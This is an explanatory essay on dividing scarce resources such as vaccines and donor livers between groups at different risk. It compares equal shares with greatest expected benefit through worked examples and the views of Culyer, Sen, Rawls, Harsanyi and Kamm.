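# Equal Shares or Greatest Expected Benefit: Dividing Scarce Resources Between Groups at Different Risk

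## The choice between equal shares and greatest expected benefit

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with who should get what. One of its standing problems is how to divide a scarce resource among people who face different risks. Two rules dominate the discussion. Under equal shares, everyone gets the same amount whatever their risk. Under greatest expected benefit, the resource goes where it is likely to do the most good. Philosophers and health economists debate the two rules in general terms, and doctors and officials have to choose between them when they allocate vaccines, organs or intensive-care beds.

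Suppose an epidemic is coming and you run a health authority with 10,000 doses of a vaccine to divide between two groups of 10,000 people each. Without the vaccine, each person in one group (older people, say) has a 10% chance of dying, and each person in the other has a 2% chance. A dose halves the recipient's risk, to 5% or 1%. Half a dose does nothing, the vaccine protects only the person who receives it, and no more will arrive in time. How many doses should each group get?

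Now suppose a transplant centre has 100 livers and 200 patients, all of whom will die without a transplant. Half of the patients have a 70% chance of surviving with one. The other half have a 30% chance, perhaps because other illnesses have weakened them. *The Efficacy and Equity of Retransplantation* (Ubel and Loewenstein, 1995) asked 138 people to divide scarce livers among candidates with these same chances. How many livers would you give to each half? Your answer and your reason may both differ from those you gave for the vaccine.

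In both examples the resource is scarce in the narrow sense that there are fewer units than people who would benefit from one. *Must We Vaccinate the Most Vulnerable?* (Curran and John, 2022) starts from the same position, with a policymaker who has too little vaccine for everyone it would plausibly help. A group is a set of people who share something that predicts their risk, such as an age band or a diagnosis. The United Kingdom's Covid-19 programme used ten groups, which Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) list in order in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, from care-home residents and their carers down to the rest of the population. In the two examples, everyone in a group has exactly the same risk, which is never true of a real age band.

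The expected benefit of a dose or a liver is the good it would do the person who gets it, weighted by its probability of doing that good. The idea comes from decision theory, where an action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. *Types of Utilitarianism*, an online textbook chapter by Chappell and co-authors, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first has the higher expected value, because it saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 75. When the only question is whether one person lives or dies, the expected benefit is the person's chance of surviving with the resource minus their chance of surviving without it.

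Aggregate benefit is the total of these benefits over everyone affected. In both examples it is the number of deaths prevented, but real planners could instead count years of life, or years adjusted for their quality. Curran and John stress that this choice can change which policy has the greater benefit. If the high-risk people in the vaccine example had 8 years left to live and the low-risk people had 50, a dose would add an expected 0.4 years for a high-risk person (5% of 8) and 0.5 for a low-risk person (1% of 50), reversing the ranking. We can set this question aside by assuming that everyone in the examples has the same number of years left to live.

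### What "equal" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes "equal" as an incomplete predicate, meaning that a claim of equality is unclear until someone specifies in what respect things are equal. When doses or livers are being divided, there are at least three possible respects, and people switch between them without noticing.

Equal shares can mean the same amount for each group or the same amount per head. In the vaccine example these coincide, because the groups are the same size and each would get 5,000 doses. If the low-risk group were four times as large, the two would differ. The same amount per group would still mean 5,000 doses each, enough for half of the high-risk people and one in eight of the others. The same amount per head would mean 2,000 doses for the high-risk group and 8,000 for the low-risk group, enough for one person in five in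 each. Governments mostly allocated doses per head in the first round of Covid-19 vaccination. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2022) describes a first stage that split doses between territories in proportion to population, after which local authorities applied their own priority rules. Here, "equal shares", or uniform allocation, means that every person, or every group in proportion to its size, gets the same amount whatever their risk.

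But each dose or liver goes to one person. With 10,000 doses for 20,000 people, half will get one and half will get none. Everyone can still have an equal chance, which is the third sense of "equal". According to *Exploring the ethics of genetic prioritisation for COVID-19 vaccines*, an allocation based purely on equality would be a lottery that ignored people's levels of need. World Health Organization guidance is narrower, recommending random allocation or first come, first served only among people whom no relevant factor distinguishes.

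Equal chances and equal group shares are easy to confuse because they give nearly the same result on average. A draw among all 20,000 people gives everyone a 50% chance, and each group will usually get within about 70 doses of 5,000. With only 100 livers, the same kind of draw could easily split them 54 to 46. Equal group shares also don't guarantee equal chances, since a clinic could receive exactly its group's share and then give the doses to the director's friends. Curran and John add that people may have the same formal opportunity to get vaccinated while history and circumstance make some of them much less likely to come forward, and then it is debatable whether their chances were equal.

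Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, in which each person gets the same quantity, from proportional equality, in which each person gets an amount proportional to what they are due. If people are due doses according to their risk, the risks of 10% and 2% are in a ratio of five to one, so proportional equality sends about 8,333 doses to the first group and 1,667 to the second. Someone who favours the high-risk group can therefore also claim to be treating people equally, in Aristotle's proportional sense.

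### What "high risk" can mean

Describing a group as "high risk", or referring to its "risk profile", can refer to either baseline risk or prognosis. Baseline risk is the probability of harm if a person does not get the resource, and prognosis is the probability of a good outcome if they do. The two examples differ in which of these they describe.

| Recipient | Survival without it | Survival with it | Expected benefit |
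|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, high-risk group | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Vaccine, low-risk group | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Liver, low-risk group | 0% | 70% | 70 points |
| Liver, high-risk group | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

In the vaccine example, high risk means more harm without the dose, so the people in most danger gain most from it. In the transplant example, every patient would die without a liver, and high risk means that the transplant is more likely to fail, so the people in most danger gain least. Much of the argument between the two rules depends on which of these situations applies, because giving priority to those in most danger also saves the most lives with the vaccine but not with the livers. Prognosis by itself can also mislead. In the table, high-risk people in the vaccine example do worse with a dose than low-risk people do (95% against 99%) but gain five times as much from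 it.

The vaccine pattern is common in medicine, because doctors often assume that a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives a table for a hypothetical treatment that removes a quarter of each patient's risk. Doctors would have to treat 100 typical patients to prevent one bad outcome, but only 20 high-risk patients. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, think the assumption of a constant fraction has no theoretical backing. In their model, patients at moderate risk gain more than those at low or high risk. This is a hypothesis from a model, so it does not overturn the usual assumption, but it is a reason to remember that the halving of risk in the vaccine example is stipulated.

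Zohny and colleagues found the same split between vaccines and ventilators during the pandemic. A vaccine could do more for people who are more vulnerable to the virus, whereas the sickest candidates for a ventilator may die even with one. They may also need the machine for longer, and one long stay can shut several other people out of intensive care. The type of resource does not settle which group gains more, though, because a vaccine might, as Zohny and colleagues note, work less well in the group that needs it more. If a dose cut the high-risk group's risk only from 10% to 9%, both groups would gain one percentage point, and with any weaker effect the low-risk group would gain more.

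Real liver patients, unlike those in the example, differ in both prognosis and urgency. *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation* combines the two in the formula U = O × E, where O is one-year survival with a transplant and E is the chance of dying within three months without one. Under a "sickest first" rule, the next liver goes to the patient most likely to die without it, but such patients are often so ill by then that they survive less well afterwards, as *Benefit in liver transplantation* explains. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, notes that allocating by urgency can lower total survival after transplant, while allocating by total benefit can mean passing over the sickest. The transplant example makes urgency the same for all 200 patients, so they differ only in prognosis.

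### Utilitarians and egalitarians

Utilitarianism is the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. The version Chappell and co-authors set out combines four commitments: only consequences matter, only well-being makes consequences good or bad, a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it, and the amounts add up across people. Under uncertainty, a utilitarian maximises the expected total, so greatest expected benefit is the natural utilitarian rule for allocating doses and livers. Utilitarians treat people as equals in the sense that nobody's life weighs more than anyone else's, but they give no weight in itself to how well-being is distributed. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives an example in which a utilitarian prefers a society where Anna has 1 unit of well-being and Bob has 100 to a society where each has 20, because 101 is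 more than 40.

Egalitarianism treats equality as the chief value of a just political system. In questions of distribution, many egalitarians start from a presumption that everyone gets an equal share unless some relevant difference justifies another split. They disagree about what should be equal. An egalitarian about shares wants people to have the same amount of the resource, and an egalitarian about chances wants them to have the same prospects. An egalitarian about outcomes looks at how people's lives actually turn out. (Someone who gives extra weight to the worse off without caring about equality as such holds a different view, prioritarianism.)

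In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens uses a small example to distinguish equality of chances from equality of outcomes. Two people face a risky plan with a 30% chance of leaving them with 20 and 2 units of well-being, and a 70% chance of leaving them with 1 and 4. A safe plan gives each of them 5. The risky plan's average expectation is 5.05, so a utilitarian narrowly prefers it. An egalitarian about chances objects that one person can expect 6.7 and the other only 3.4. Tossing a coin to decide who takes which place easily meets this objection, since both then expect 5.05. An egalitarian about outcomes still objects, because the two will end up at either 20 and 2 or 1 and 4 whatever happens.

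In the vaccine case, an egalitarian about shares gives each group 5,000 doses, and an egalitarian about chances holds a lottery among all 20,000 people. But "chance" can mean the chance of getting a dose or the chance of surviving the epidemic, and anyone who wants to equalise the second has to favour the high-risk group. An egalitarian about outcomes compares death rates, and so also leans towards the high-risk group. In the liver case, the same concern for outcomes is a reason to favour the patients with a 30% chance, although each liver does less good there.

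*Justice and Access to Health Care*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes another case of equal treatment without equal results. A health system gives every worker with a serious lung disease the same good care but does little about the workplace hazards that cause it. Everyone who falls ill has an equal chance of a cure, but that does not make up for their unequal chances of falling ill.

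## Why equal shares leave unequal outcomes

In the vaccine example, 1,000 people in the high-risk group and 200 in the low-risk group die if no one is vaccinated. If the health authority splits its 10,000 doses equally, 5,000 people in each group get one. A dose lowers a high-risk person's chance of dying by five percentage points and a low-risk person's by one, so the doses prevent 250 deaths in the high-risk group and 50 in the low-risk group, 300 in total. The remaining deaths are 750 in the high-risk group and 150 in the low-risk group. The gap between the groups narrows from 800 deaths to 600, but a high-risk person is still five times as likely to die as a low-risk person.

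Equal shares don't change the ratio of deaths between the groups. Half of each group gets a dose, and a dose halves the recipient's risk, so deaths fall by a quarter in each group, from 1,000 to 750 and from 200 to 150. The ratio stays at five to one at any level of supply, as long as the vaccine cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction. Even 20,000 doses, enough for everybody, would leave 500 and 100 deaths.

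Now suppose the authority sends all 10,000 doses to the high-risk group. They prevent 500 deaths, leaving 500 in the high-risk group and 200 in the low-risk group, so the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1 and the gap to 300. Every 100 doses moved from the low-risk group to the high-risk group prevent four more deaths on average and narrow the gap by six. Someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who wants the most similar death rates will therefore agree that the high-risk group should get every dose. The death rates will still be unequal, because the high-risk group loses more people when fully vaccinated than the low-risk group loses when unvaccinated.

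In the transplant example, by contrast, the two groups start out equally badly off, because all 200 patients die without a liver. If each group gets 50 livers, 35 patients survive in the group with the better prognosis and 15 in the other, 50 in all. Equal shares therefore create an inequality. A lottery does the same on average. Everyone has a 50% chance of getting a liver, but the overall chance of survival is 35% in the better-prognosis group and 15% in the other.

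The surgeons would save the most patients, 70, by giving every liver to the group with the better prognosis, and nobody in the other group would survive. To get the same number of survivors in each group they would have to give 30 livers to the better-prognosis group and 70 to the other, which saves 21 and 21, or 42 in all. Each liver moved towards the worse prognosis narrows the difference between the groups by one survivor and costs 0.4 of a life on average. Going all the way from the largest total to equal survival costs 28 lives. Equal shares fall between the two, 20 lives short of the largest total and with a difference of 20 survivors remaining. (How much total benefit a decision-maker would give up for a more equal distribution is what economists express with the inequality-aversion parameter, epsilon.)

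Benefit and equality of outcome agree in the vaccine example and conflict in the transplant example. They agree when the people who would do worse anyway also gain more from each unit. If the vaccine were much less effective in the high-risk group, the health authority would face the same conflict as the surgeons. For example, if a dose cut that group's risk only to 9.5%, giving all the doses to that group would prevent 50 deaths, while giving them all to the low-risk group would prevent 100.

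### When each extra unit does less

In both examples, every unit given to a group does as much good as the one before, until the group runs out of people. Most resources have diminishing returns instead. The first nurse in a district does more good than the twentieth, and a vaccination campaign reaches willing people before hard-to-reach ones. Diminishing returns change the best split from "everything to one group" to something in between.

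Take the two groups from the vaccine example, with 1,000 and 200 expected deaths, and suppose that the authority is now dividing two units of nursing, which it can cut as finely as it likes. If the high-risk group gets x units and the low-risk group gets y, the deaths prevented, in hundreds, are

10(1 − e^−x) and 2(1 − e^−y), with x + y = 2.

One unit given to a group prevents 63% of its deaths (1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718), and a second prevents 63% of those that remain. With equal shares of one unit per group, the nurses prevent about 759 deaths.

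The best split depends on the marginal benefit, which is the extra good that a little more nursing does in each group. This is the slope of each group's curve, 10e^−x for the high-risk group and 2e^−y for the low-risk group. At equal shares the slopes are 3.68 and 0.74, so moving a little nursing to the high-risk group gains about five times what it loses. The authority should keep moving nursing until the slopes are equal, since no further move then helps. Setting 10e^−x = 2e^−y gives e^(x − y) = 5, so x − y is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. Since x and y add up to 2, x is about 1.80 and y about 0.20. This split prevents 871 deaths, 112 more than equal shares. If the authority had less than 1.61 units in total, the high-risk group's slope would be steeper at every split, so that group should get everything.

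Under the rule of equal marginal benefit, a planner who wants the largest total benefit divides a resource so that one more unit would do the same good in any group. The resulting shares are usually unequal when groups respond differently.

The split that prevents the most deaths also leaves the same number of deaths in each group, 165. This is a coincidence of these curves, in which the marginal benefit of nursing equals the number of deaths still left to prevent, so equalising one equalises the other. It would not generally hold for other curves.

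Equal shares cost less as supply grows, though the cost in lives goes up before it comes down:

| Units of nursing | Deaths prevented, equal shares | Deaths prevented, best split | Lives lost by sharing equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 265 | 393 | 128 |
| 1 | 472 | 632 | 160 |
| 2 | 759 | 871 | 112 |
| 4 | 1,038 | 1,079 | 41 |

The loss from equal shares is small in absolute terms when there is very little to divide. As a share of what the authority could have achieved, it falls as supply grows, from about a third at half a unit to 4% at four units. The choice of rule therefore matters most, proportionally, when the shortage is worst. Once both groups have plenty, another unit does little good in either, so a misplaced one hardly matters.

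Diminishing returns can also favor equal shares when groups respond alike and the resource has been divided unevenly. *Quantifying the direct and indirect impact of COVID-19 vaccination* (2025) estimates that if every local government area in the Australian state of Victoria had reached the same vaccination coverage, with the same total number of doses, there would have been about 61,000 infections (range 56,000 to 66,000) instead of 79,000, and about 470 deaths instead of 610. Equal coverage would have helped because doses did more good where coverage was low. These figures come from a model and concern differences in coverage between places, so they aren't evidence for ignoring differences in risk between people.

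### When each extra unit does more

In the vaccine example, a dose protects only the person who receives it. Real vaccines often slow transmission too, so a dose can do more good the more people around the recipient are already vaccinated. If enough people are immune, an outbreak can't take off and the unvaccinated are also protected, which is called herd immunity. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives herd immunity as an example of increasing returns, with a threshold typically at 60 to 70% of the population.

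With increasing returns, equal shares can be wasteful even between groups that are the same in every way. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, used an old formula for the final size of an epidemic to show this. Let N be the size of a town, V the number vaccinated beforehand, and R0 the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The number Z who eventually catch the disease solves

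Z = (N − V)(1 − e^(−R0 × Z/N)).

The bracket on the right is an unvaccinated person's chance of being infected, which rises with the number of other people infected. If V is at least N(1 − 1/R0), the outbreak does not take off.

Suppose there are two towns of 10,000 people with no contact between them, a disease with an R0 of 2, and 5,000 doses of a perfect vaccine. Without vaccine, 7,968 people are infected in each town. If one town gets all 5,000 doses, it just reaches its herd immunity threshold and has no epidemic, while the other town still has 7,968 cases. If each town gets 2,500 doses, each has 4,371 cases, for a total of 8,742, which is 774 more. Equal shares lead to more cases because the first 2,500 doses given to a town prevent 3,597 infections and the next 2,500 prevent 4,371, so the second batch prevents more infections in the town that received the first.

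Nothing about the people in either town explains why they should get it. A coin toss would give everyone the same chance of living in the protected town, but afterwards one town would be safe and 80% of the other would have been infected. Keeling and Shattock thought the public would find such a policy unacceptable. Their own calculations were for populations of 100,000 and 200,000, where the best policy is even odder because it gives a small stockpile entirely to the smaller population, but gives a stockpile above a certain size entirely to the larger one.

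This result is fragile, however. With 10,000 doses the two towns should share equally, since 5,000 each prevents both epidemics and giving everything to one town leaves the other with all its cases. Keeling and Shattock also found that the best split becomes more even when infection can pass between the populations or when each contains people at special risk. Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*, tested many more variations, starting from two identical populations of a million. Concentrating doses did better in some simple cases, but usually by a small margin. Even a little mixing between the populations made proportional shares the best choice. So did a late or slow roll-out, because many people had already caught the disease by the time doses were given. A planner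 who concentrates doses also has to know where the threshold is, and overshooting it wastes doses that the other population could have used.

Equal shares between populations did especially well when Joshi and colleagues counted deaths instead of infections. They assumed that a quarter of each population was five times as likely to die if infected, and that each population vaccinated those people first. Proportional shares were then best almost from the first doses. This division treats the two populations equally but the people within them very unequally. It follows from the rule of equal marginal benefit, since the most useful doses in each population go to its high-risk people.

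Blanchet and colleagues focus on how uncertain the total loss is. Suppose a planner can make two of three buildings earthquake-proof, or give each building a two-thirds chance of standing. One building collapses on average either way. With two buildings secured, exactly one collapses. With equal protection, anywhere from none to all three could collapse, depending on whether the buildings tend to fail together. Blanchet and colleagues prove that a more equal distribution of survival chances always widens the range of possible totals when nobody knows how the individual risks are linked. A planner who fears the worst case therefore has a reason to avoid equal shares here, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

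*When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the split matters in an epidemic as the difference in final infections or deaths between the best and worst ways of dividing the same doses among age groups. In the vaccine example, that difference would be 400 deaths, since the best split prevents 500 and the worst 100. In the paper's model, with enough doses for 30% of the population, the difference depends on how two effects of vaccination compare. Doses can slow transmission if they go to people with many contacts, and they can directly protect those who benefit most. When the two effects are in balance, the marginal benefit is similar across age groups and many splits do almost equally well, including one in proportion to population. When one clearly outweighs the other, a bad split leads to many more infections or deaths than the best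 one.

As the disease becomes more infectious, the best split also shifts from people with many contacts towards people who gain most directly. This shift may happen at different levels of infectiousness depending on whether the planner is minimising infections or deaths. Between those levels, the plan that minimises infections can let more people die than necessary. So in the same epidemic, equal shares may do almost as well as the best split on one measure but not on the other.

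### Six principles for one budget

Health economists distinguish more kinds of equality than equal amounts, chances and outcomes. Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, compares six principles of fairness by drawing a curve of all the combinations of health that a fixed budget can buy for two groups. Each principle picks a point on the curve. Applied to the two examples, his principles give these splits:

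| Principle | Doses to high-risk / low-risk | Deaths prevented | Livers to 70% group / 30% group | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources per head | 5,000 / 5,000 | 300 | 50 / 50 | 50 |
| Equal health (or as near as possible) | 10,000 / 0 | 500 | 30 / 70 | 42 |
| Equal gain in health | 1,667 / 8,333 | 167 | 30 / 70 | 42 |
| Equal value for each life saved | 10,000 / 0 | 500 | 100 / 0 | 70 |
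| Keeping the existing ratio of deaths | 5,000 / 5,000 | 300 | 30 / 70 | 42 |
| Allocation by need (risk without the resource) | 8,333 / 1,667 | 433 | 50 / 50 | 50 |

No two principles give the same answer in both examples. Equal health and equal value for each life give the same answer for the vaccine, but their answers for the livers differ by 28 lives. Equal resources and allocation by need give the same answer for the livers, because every patient will die without a transplant, but different answers for the vaccine.

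Under the equal-gain rule in the table, the authority prevents 83 deaths in each group. To do this, it has to send five-sixths of the doses to the lower-risk group, because preventing a death there takes five times as many doses as in the high-risk group. Most people who say that everyone should benefit equally from a vaccine probably don't intend this allocation.

The number of doses needed to keep the existing distribution depends on whether you measure it by the ratio of deaths, as in the table, or the ratio of survivors, which is 90 to 98 before the vaccine. Preserving the ratio of survivors would take only about 1,550 doses for the high-risk group, instead of 5,000.

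"Need" is ambiguous too. The table uses the common meaning, on which people in worse health or greater danger need more. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, prefers to define need as the resources it would take to use up a person's capacity to benefit. On that definition, every person in the vaccine example needs exactly one dose and every patient in the transplant example needs exactly one liver. The groups therefore have equal needs, and treating equal needs equally means giving them equal shares in both examples. The high-risk group does not get the 3,333 extra doses it would get under the common meaning.

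He uses two pairs of imaginary patients to show why this bothers him. Anthony and Betty are equally ill and would respond equally well to treatment, so giving them equal amounts of care leaves them equally healthy and satisfies every principle. Charlie and Dawn are also equally ill, and doing everything possible would take the same spending for each, but Dawn could recover fully and Charlie only a little. Equal spending leaves Dawn much healthier than Charlie. The transplant example has the same structure, with Dawn in the 70% group and Charlie in the 30% group.

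Culyer concludes that equal health should come first. He argues that health care matters because people need health to flourish, so it would be perverse to judge the distribution of care by anything but the distribution of health it produces. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992) had reached a similar view, arguing that equal spending, need, initial health and capacity to benefit each lead to anomalies that equal health avoids. In *Need, equality and social justice* they also dispute the common belief that distributing by need promotes equality.

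The argument shows that equal spending can't be justified as a means to equal health, except between people like Anthony and Betty. It is less convincing as a case for equal health however much health is lost overall. In the transplant example, equal health would mean losing 28 lives, and those patients needed health to flourish as much as anyone. Culyer partly allows for this. He doubts that it is ethical to make healthy people less healthy for the sake of equality, and accepts that there may be compromises where more equality would mean less health in total.

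Culyer also argues that efficiency and equity don't inherently conflict, and that the real conflict is between one idea of equity and another. He calls an allocation efficient if nobody's health could be improved without making someone else's worse. Every row of the table meets this definition, since every dose and liver goes to someone it would help. His conclusion is true on that definition, and it usefully reminds us that the goal of saving the most lives is itself an idea of fairness, in which every life counts the same. But it can mislead, because people who complain that equality is inefficient usually mean that it saves fewer lives, and in that sense equality and efficiency still conflict in the transplant example.

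In one of his cases, the groups have the same prognosis. They are identical except that one lives in remote mountains, where treating a patient costs five times as much. For every patient the health service treats there, five in the lowlands go untreated. If the service spent the same amount per head on both groups, it would treat mountain patients at a fifth of the lowland rate. To treat both groups at the same rate, it would have to spend five times as much per head in the mountains.

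### The same goods in different lives

The mountain patients would need more money to get the same care. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the more general point that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He begins with a cake to be divided among several people, each of whom gets less extra satisfaction from each further slice. A utilitarian will divide it so that everyone's marginal utility, the satisfaction from a little more cake, is the same, which is the rule of equal marginal benefit again. If everyone has the same tastes, they get equal slices and equal satisfaction. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the utilitarian was only trying to maximise total satisfaction.

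Suppose one person is disabled and gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as another, whom Sen calls a pleasure-wizard. Using the same kind of curve as before, the disabled person's satisfaction is 1 − e^−x and the pleasure-wizard's is 2(1 − e^−y), where x and y are their incomes and add up to two units. With equal incomes, their satisfaction is 0.63 and 1.26. A utilitarian would move income to the pleasure-wizard until the slopes of the two curves match, which changes their satisfaction to 0.48 and 1.48. The disabled person, who was already worse off at the same income, now has less income as well. Making them equally well off, at 0.78 each, would require giving the disabled person about three-quarters of the income.

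In the nursing example, the group with the higher risk of death had the steeper curve, so the utilitarian favoured it. Here the worse-off person has the flatter curve, so the utilitarian favours the better-off person. Sen objects that utilitarianism favours the worse off only when they also happen to gain more. He doesn't claim that disabled people always gain less from extra income, and if they gained more, utilitarianism would favour them.

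Equal shares don't solve the problem, and neither do theories that look only at goods. Sen's main target here is the philosopher John Rawls, who judged how well off people are by their holdings of "primary goods" such as income, liberties and opportunities. On Rawls's theory, inequalities in these goods must benefit those who have the least of them. A disabled person with an average income doesn't have the least, so gets nothing extra for being disabled. Rawls thought hard cases like this could distract our moral judgement. Sen replied that they exist all the same, and that they are only extreme examples of how everyone's needs vary with health, climate, work and even body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism, of caring about goods rather than what goods do for people.

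Equal shares of a vaccine also leave unequal outcomes, since a dose does more for some people than for others and nothing for someone who can't get to the clinic.

Sen thinks that equalising satisfaction instead of goods fails as well. Suppose the disabled person has a cheerful temperament and is as satisfied as anyone else. It still seems wrong to conclude that there is no case for providing a wheelchair, because the person lacks the ability to move about. Sen therefore proposes comparing "basic capabilities", the things a person is actually able to do, such as moving around, getting enough to eat and taking part in the life of the community. He admits that someone would have to decide how to weigh capabilities against one another, and that different societies would do it differently.

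For a vaccine or a liver, most of this difficulty disappears because the capability at stake is staying alive. But knowing what to measure doesn't tell us how to distribute it. Sen points out that we could use an index of capabilities to make people more equal, or, as a utilitarian would, to direct resources to where they would add most to the index. Surgeons who care only about what livers do for people could still defend either saving 70 patients from one group or saving 21 from each.

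## The case for allocating by expected benefit

The argument for giving all 100 livers to the patients with the better prognosis fits into four lines:

1. Each person's good counts equally, whoever the person is.
2. Equal goods add up, so a benefit to two people is worth twice as much as the same benefit to one.
3. A unit that goes to someone who gains little from it can't go to someone else who would gain more.
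4. So each unit should go where its expected benefit is greatest.

The health economist Alan Williams defended nearly the same position in a short reply to the philosopher John Harris's *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), printed straight after it in the same journal. Williams held that a given improvement in health has the same value whoever gets it, and that everyone has a responsibility to discriminate where necessary so that limited resources do the most good.

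Strictly, the last line also depends on a 70% chance of saving a life being worth seven-tenths of a saved life. And it depends on only the size of the benefit mattering, so that a past injustice or a person's claim to an equal chance has no weight of its own.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The early utilitarians hardly argued for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act over everyone concerned, and never explained why they should sum them instead of combining them in some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument, in the form of a theorem about rankings of risky prospects. It has three assumptions:

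- Each person's ranking, of what is better or worse for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, of what is better or worse for everyone taken together, obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

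The axioms are rules of consistency. For example, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Anyone who obeys the axioms ranks prospects as if they gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and compared the probability-weighted averages. Harsanyi proved that, under the three assumptions, the overall utility of an outcome must be a weighted sum of its utilities for each person.

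In the transplant example, each patient either lives or dies, and everyone who lives has the same number of years left. If living has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, a patient's expected utility is their chance of survival. By Harsanyi's theorem, the value of an allocation is then a weighted sum of the 200 patients' chances of survival. With equal weights, that sum is the expected number of survivors, and the best allocation is the one that is expected to save 70.

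The premise that each person's good counts equally is separate from the theorem. Without it, a surgeon could count each life in the 30% group as two and a half lives, give that group every liver, and still satisfy all three assumptions.

The theorem conflicts with the view, held by many egalitarians, that giving people a fair chance is valuable in itself. If two patients with identical prospects need the same liver, and giving it to either would be equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Someone who agrees with Diamond can accept the axioms for each person's own ranking and reject them for the overall ranking.

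*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, so the Pareto principle also needs care. Suppose all 200 patients wrongly believe they are in the 70% group. They would all prefer the plan that gives that group every liver, including the 100 who have no chance under it. Their agreement would not count in the plan's favor, because it rests on a false belief. Some economists therefore defer to people about their tastes but not about the facts, and the surgeons should use the best survival estimates, whatever the patients believe.

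Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a patient is indifferent between ten more years for certain and an even chance of 30 years or immediate death. On Harsanyi's scale, ten years is worth half as much to this patient as 30. But perhaps ten years is only a third as good, and the patient is just cautious. In that case, the quantity Harsanyi showed we should add up is not well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was making a vague word precise, and the dispute is mostly about what the word means. The objection doesn't affect the transplant example, which has only two possible outcomes and so no intermediate one to place on the scale. It would matter if the patients had different numbers of years left.

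### Choosing without knowing your group

In his other argument, Harsanyi imagined a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. He thought this person's rational choice would match the moral one, because someone who might be anyone has to consider everyone's interests.

Suppose you are one of the 200 liver patients and don't know which group you are in. You have a 50% chance of being in each, so your overall chance of survival is the average of the two groups' chances:

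| Rule | Survival in the 70% group | Survival in the 30% group | Survival if you don't know your group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected benefit (100 / 0 livers) | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| Equal shares (50 / 50) | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Equal survival (30 / 70) | 21% | 21% | 21% |

If you want to live, you should choose the first rule. The same reasoning favours giving every dose of the vaccine to the high-risk group. If you don't know your group, your risk of dying is 3.5% under that rule, 4.5% under equal shares and 5.5% if the low-risk group gets every dose. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies this reasoning to a rescuer who can reach either one sailor or five before a storm. A sailor who didn't know which boat they were in would have a five-in-six chance of living if the rescuer always went to the larger group, and an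 even chance if the rescuer tossed a coin.

Rawls used the same device, which he called the veil of ignorance, but reached a different conclusion. He thought people behind the veil would pick the option with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin. If the worst case means the prospects of the worse-off group, maximin favours equal survival, since 21% is better than 15% or 0%. If it means the worst thing that can happen to a person, that is death under every allocation rule, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

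*QALYs and the original position*, a set of notes for a philosophy class at Pomona College, lists the conditions under which Rawls thought maximin made sense. They include being unable to estimate the probabilities and having an acceptable option that avoids the worst outcome. Neither condition holds for the liver patients, because they know the probabilities and no rule saves everyone. Someone who chose equal survival anyway would cut their chance of living by two-fifths, from 35% to 21%, so that that chance would not depend on their group.

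A better objection is that a patient with a 30% chance of survival knows which group they are in and never agreed to anything. It isn't obvious why a choice they would have made in ignorance should bind them now. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, the philosopher Frances Kamm denies that what people would choose in ignorance determines how an impartial distributor should decide. When you take a gamble in your own life, you may gain or lose, but when surgeons give every liver to one group, some people gain and others lose.

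### Gains to one person, losses to another

Rawls made this point central to his case against utilitarianism. It is sensible to have a painful operation now to be healthy later, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the health. Utilitarians, he argued, accept losses for some people because others gain more, as though a whole society were one such person, even though people are separate and nobody experiences the total.

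Kamm discusses a medical version from an article by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer concluded that if everyone were indifferent between ten years with quadriplegia and five years without it, curing two people of quadriplegia would be as good as saving someone else's life, provided all three would live for ten years. Kamm objects that a trade-off people would make within their own lives doesn't settle what to do when the gains and losses fall on different people. She also points out that the same reasoning could give curing 21 damaged ankles priority over saving someone who could live for ten more years. If a damaged ankle made life 5% less good, curing it would be worth half a year over ten years.

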